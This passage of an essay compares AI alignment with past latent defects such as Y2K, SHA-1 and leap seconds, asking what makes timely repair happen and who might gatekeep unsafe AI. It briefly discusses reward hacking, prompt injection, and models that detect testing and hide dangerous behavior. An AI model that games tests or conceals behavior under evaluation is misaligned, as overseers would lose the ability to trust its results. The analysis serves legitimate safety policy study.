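Deferred repairs often lose the people responsible for them. OpenAI still works on alignment, but it disbanded its Superalignment team before AI agents could do the research the team had planned to give them.

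OpenAI did better with a capability target. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced it had met the first goal, a day after acknowledging another case of misaligned behavior.

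OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI judged the result by its own measurements. It says people still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue, so the intern mainly does the kind of work at which Kirgis's agents succeeded.

Figures that OpenAI released in November are more mixed. Its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They did well at monitoring the training of new models, but failed 75 percent of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models. These figures are compatible with the September announcement, since a system can finish some tasks that take days and still fail about half of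 those that take an afternoon. But a supervisor who doesn't know in advance which ones will fail has to check them all.

OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward the March 2028 target. If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI systems that are better at research than any human will arrive in 2027, and the company will have less time than it planned to find out whether it can trust those systems' work on alignment.

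## What distinguishes the defects that were fixed in time

Anyone who leaves alignment to later AI systems is betting that somebody will finish the work before serious failures begin. People have fixed some latent defects in time, but not others.

| Defect | Who knew, and when | Deadline | Known repair | Who pays; who gets hurt | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-digit years in critical US government systems | Computer scientists, 1960 | 1 January 2000 | Four-digit years | Agencies; agencies and the public | Few serious failures. Repaired in time, partly with windows |
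| 32-bit clocks in maintained software | Programmers, by 1999 | 19 January 2038 | 64-bit clocks | Developers; users | Mostly repaired already |
| 32-bit clocks in installed devices | Programmers, by 1999 | 19 January 2038, or whenever an attacker changes the clock | 64-bit clocks, if the device accepts updates | Makers and owners; owners and the public | Still open |
| Shortage of IPv4 addresses | Engineers, 1990 | Central pool empty in 2011 | IPv6, since 1998 | Each provider; mostly newcomers | Worked around by sharing addresses |
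| MD5 in certificates | Cryptographers, 1993 | Unknown in advance | SHA-1, since 1995 | Certificate authorities; website visitors | Forgeries. Repaired late |
| SHA-1 in website certificates | Cryptographers, 2005 | None until browser makers set one | Stronger hash functions | Website owners; visitors | Repaired in time |
| RC4 in Windows logins | Cryptographers, 1995 | Unknown in advance | AES, since 2008 | Microsoft and its customers; the customers | Break-ins. Repaired late |
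| Public-key cryptography | Mathematicians, 1994 | Unknown | New standards, since 2024 | System owners; anyone with secrets | Still open |
| Clocks that can't handle leap seconds | Operators, by 2012 | Uncertain | Rewritten software | Software owners; their customers | Crashes, then worked around by changing the standard |
| Reward hacking and prompt injection | Researchers, 2016 and 2022 | No single date | None | AI developers; users and third parties | Still open |

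Only three of the ten defects count as repaired in time, and one of those hasn't reached its deadline yet. Six factors might explain the difference: a fixed date, a known repair, a failure that owners can rehearse, costs that fall on whoever has to act, a gatekeeper able to refuse, and the lack of a cheap workaround. Each has at least one counterexample.

### Dates and known repairs

An approaching date does speed people up. US government agencies repaired their date fields much faster once they had less than two years left.

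The US federal government had 99.9 percent of its critical systems ready for 2000, but just under 20 percent of its internet domains ready for its 2012 IPv6 target. Both jobs had a deadline and a known repair. The difference is that an agency could miss the IPv6 deadline and carry on as before. SHA-1 had no deadline until browser makers set one, and websites dropped it in time because browsers would otherwise have rejected them. A deadline that people choose seems to work about as well as one built into the defect, if somebody enforces it.

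The year 2038 problem has a deadline as firm as Y2K's, yet Umbelino was still finding vulnerable fuel tank monitors in 2025. This is weak evidence that a firm deadline doesn't help, because the owners still have more than eleven years left.

All three defects that people fixed in time had a known repair. A known repair makes a timely fix possible, but it predicts very little about when people will apply it, and many owners had one they didn't use. Some certificate authorities were still using MD5 in 2008, long after SHA-1 was available. Windows networks had AES for about eighteen years before Microsoft turned RC4 off by default.

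### Whether owners can rehearse the failure

*Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a software maintenance specialist who hopes alignment will go more like Y2K than COVID-19, suggests several reasons why people dealt with Y2K so much better. Most of the work fell to specialists, although the building company Bovis also had to warn the owners of 870 buildings that their heating or alarms might fail. The work had a definite end. There was also no adversary, so a bank that had fixed its systems didn't have to worry about a new variant of the bug.

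Owners could also set a computer's date forward and see what would happen if they did nothing. One commenter thought this "must've been the decisive factor", because decisions are much easier when people can test, with little effort, what happens if they don't act.

Chrysler's test supports the commenter's point. After the security system locked everyone in or out of the plant, Chrysler no longer had to rely on a consultant's forecast. Rehearsals also show which systems can be left alone, as Kraft found when most of its controllers turned out not to use dates.

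But rehearsal can't explain every case. Setting the clock forward to 2038 is just as easy, and manufacturers still sold devices that fail the test. Nobody had publicly produced a SHA-1 collision, so website owners couldn't rehearse one, but most of them switched anyway. A demonstration may also persuade only the people whose own system fails in it. The researchers' MD5 forgery in 2008 was in effect a public rehearsal, and RapidSSL's owner stopped using MD5 that day, but a Microsoft licensing service was still signing with it when researchers discovered Flame in 2012.

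Another commenter instead emphasized lead time and whether the work ends, an explanation that fits the other cases at least as well. Companies had about three years to budget for a one-time investment in date repairs, while governments had about three weeks to decide on COVID-19 measures that everyone then had to keep up indefinitely. The commenter grouped acid rain and the ozone layer with Y2K. Replacing a SHA-1 certificate was also a one-time job, whereas a provider that adopts IPv6 has to run two protocols for years. Alignment may be closer to IPv6, because developers have to check each new generation of models again.

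### Who pays and who can refuse

Owners have more reason to pay for a repair if the failure would hurt them. Companies facing the year 2000 risked failures in their own payroll and invoicing. With IPv4, existing providers would have paid for the repair, but newcomers bore most of the shortage, and the repair stalled.

Website certificates don't fit this explanation, because site owners paid for the fix even though a forged certificate mainly harms visitors. They paid because browser makers threatened to turn their visitors away. A gatekeeper can therefore give people a reason to fix a defect that mainly harms others, so these two explanations aren't really independent.

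A gatekeeper doesn't guarantee a timely fix, though. Microsoft and the card networks' council were both slow to refuse their own customers. OpenBSD's developers, by contrast, needed no gatekeeper to fix their clocks because they controlled all the code.

A gatekeeper must also be able to tell a repaired system from an unrepaired one. Browser makers could do this easily because every certificate specifies the hash function used to sign it.

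### Cheap workarounds and routine replacement

SHA-1 is a good test of how an easy workaround affects whether a defect gets fixed, because websites and Git both used the flawed algorithm. Websites had no convenient workaround, so their owners replaced SHA-1. Git's developers found a way to block the known attacks, and most Git projects still use SHA-1. Address sharing similarly let networks keep using IPv4 instead of moving to IPv6.

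Windowing is the counterexample, because it was cheap and widely available before 2000 and critical systems were still ready in time. But it left an unknown number of two-digit years in place. A cheap workaround can prevent the failure while making people less likely to remove the defect. That may be acceptable if the workaround lasts, as address sharing has so far.

Comparing websites with Git is more informative than comparing ciphers with date fields, because the cases differ in fewer ways. Such close comparisons also suggest routine replacement as a seventh explanation. Expiring certificates and new computers spread a repair without each owner deciding to make it. Fuel tank monitors and old routers stay in place until somebody makes a special effort to replace them.

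### Changing the standard instead of the software

Sometimes people can remove the condition that triggers a defect instead of changing the software. Because the Earth's rotation is irregular, timekeepers have occasionally added a leap second since 1972 to keep Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world's standard time, within 0.9 seconds of time measured by that rotation. A leap second gives the last minute of the day 61 seconds, which some software couldn't handle. In 2012 a leap second crashed Reddit and other websites and disrupted an Australian airline's booking system, stranding passengers, according to 许 (2026), in *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒*.

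*The Quiet Demise of the Leap Second* (Explaining Science, 2026) describes how Google worked around the leap second at the end of 2016. For 20 hours, Google made each second on its clocks about 14 millionths of a second longer, which absorbed the extra second without creating a 61-second minute.

Then the Earth sped up slightly, and timekeepers faced the possibility of having to remove a second for the first time. Experts at a 2025 workshop estimated that the chance of this would reach 30 percent by 2035. *Leap second proposal will keep software stacks in sync* (Schuman, 2026) quotes a draft resolution that calls critical infrastructure "largely unprepared" and compares the likely cost of preparing with that of the millennium bug. The draft argues for a change, so it may overstate the cost. But even a much smaller cost would be hard to justify if there was a 70 percent chance that nobody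 would need the repair by 2035.

On 15 October 2026, member countries voted to stop adjusting UTC from 20 May 2027 and let it drift from the Earth's rotation by as much as an hour. They had agreed to end leap seconds by 2035, so the vote brought the deadline forward by eight years, which is rare for a technical deadline.

Explaining Science expects the hour to take thousands of years to build up. Its own figures suggest about one thousand. The average day is now about 0.6 milliseconds longer than 24 hours, and the long-term trend adds 1.8 milliseconds per century. After t centuries, the difference in seconds is therefore about

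22t + 33t²

which reaches 3,600 when t is about 10.

The change is a very good workaround, but it doesn't fix the programs that can't handle a 59-second minute. It was possible because one international body controlled the standard and few people need their clocks to match the Earth's rotation to the second.

The nearest equivalent in AI is to limit the situations in which a fault can do harm, for instance by not letting one system both read strangers' messages and make payments. But no single body can decide this for every developer, and customers want the features they would have to give up, whereas hardly anybody wanted leap seconds.

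### Where alignment stands

Alignment has no fixed deadline. The blog post *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K* (Bryan, 2026) complains that AI risk is perpetually "five years away". Somebody could still set deadlines, as browser makers did for SHA-1. Each new model's release is an obvious one, since a gatekeeper could block it.

AI alignment also has no known fix. *How hard a problem is alignment* compares the effort needed to making steam engines safe and to the Apollo program, and puts the work at 10 to 20 percent done. That is one person's guess, but it comes from someone who suspects the problem may not be extremely hard and still thinks researchers aren't on track to finish in time.

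Rehearsal works for some faults. For example, AI agents can try hundreds of training methods against a known fault because a program scores each attempt. But some AI models can detect that they are being tested, which a payroll program can't do when someone sets its clock forward. Good results may therefore mean that a system is safe or that it is good at hiding dangerous behavior. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who hid his doping. Rehearsals can also do harm. Chrysler's test shut down its own plant, and OpenAI's test led to a break-in at another company.

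That break-in also shows that the harm falls partly on outsiders, although OpenAI suffered some of it through delays to its research. Developers have many easy workarounds, which reduces the pressure to find a repair. These workarounds let much more of the problem through than address sharing does, so they are less likely to hide it.

Routine replacement is the most encouraging factor. AI companies release new models several times a year and can update the ones on their own servers without users having to do anything. If a fix were found, it could spread quickly, except to models that people have already downloaded.

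### Who could refuse an unsafe AI system

It is still unclear whether alignment will have an effective gatekeeper. In December 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

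The auditors who pressed companies to prepare for 2000 could withhold approval of the accounts, and every large company needed that approval. An AI auditor hired under these pledges has nothing comparable to withhold. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups argued that audits must be mandatory and independent.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three bills in Congress would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

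| Bill | Who would test the models | What developers would have to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Meet government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Get approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | Undergo evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards |

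The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would move some of the cost onto the people able to prevent the harm. It would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would start only 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not apply until July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for a fully fledged AI researcher. The power to issue emergency halting orders would start almost immediately.

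None of the three is law. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Companies are also trying to influence the rules. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), an opinion piece, argues that a draft Anthropic circulated to lawmakers could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Symantec similarly tried to weaken a rule it was subject to when it sought to delay the ban on SHA-1 certificates.

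Insurers could refuse to cover developers with poor safeguards, but this would work only if developers were liable for enough of the damage to want insurance. Insurers also have no record of past losses from which to price an unprecedented disaster. Large customers could refuse to buy or demand evidence about the product they use, but they have less influence over models that a company tests internally, like the main one in the Hugging Face break-in. A large buyer can also set requirements and then fail to enforce them on itself, as the federal government did in its IPv6 program.

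All these gatekeepers would have trouble telling a safe model from an unsafe one. A bank's auditor in 1998 could ask for the results of a test run with the clock set to 2000. An AI regulator with full legal power to refuse a model would still have to decide how far to trust the model's test results, which may be harder than getting that power.

### How the comparison can mislead

The older cases could make alignment look harder than it is. Better tools made date repairs far cheaper than forecasters had expected, and AI could do the same for alignment research. The lack of a single deadline may also help, because when failures come one at a time, developers can learn from the early ones, as OpenAI has tried to do since the July break-in.

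They could also make alignment look too easy. A two-digit year was the same defect in 1999 as in 1970, and nobody was trying to make it more powerful. Bryan points out that millions of people are trying to make AI more powerful and autonomous. The same fault in an AI system can therefore do more damage each year. AI also brings other deadlines forward, as it did when unreleased models found weaknesses in cryptography already in use.

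AI systems also face attackers, as ciphers do and the Y2K bug did not. A SHA-1 collision doesn't work against the hash function that replaced SHA-1, but an attacker whose prompt injection stops working can rewrite it and try again.

### How much ten cases can prove

With so few cases, some explanation is likely to fit by luck. Suppose a factor has nothing to do with the outcome and matches it in each of ten cases with the probability of a coin toss. The chance that it matches in at least eight is

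(1 + 10 + 45) ÷ 1,024 ≈ 5.5%

Someone who tries six independent factors of this kind has about a 29 percent chance of finding at least one that fits this well by luck. The real chance is higher, because explanations are easy to think of after learning how the cases ended. Several cases also involve the same companies and the same cryptographers, so there are fewer than ten independent cases.

A better test would use a large number of obscure defects. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, publishes a list of more than a thousand software flaws that attackers have already exploited, with a date by which federal civilian agencies must fix each one. Researchers could compare how quickly those agencies and private companies repair the same flaws. Since the dates don't bind the companies, the difference would give some idea of how much an enforced deadline speeds up repairs, although agencies and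 companies differ in other ways. Researchers would learn much less about alignment from such a study, because nearly every flaw on the list already has a known fix or workaround.
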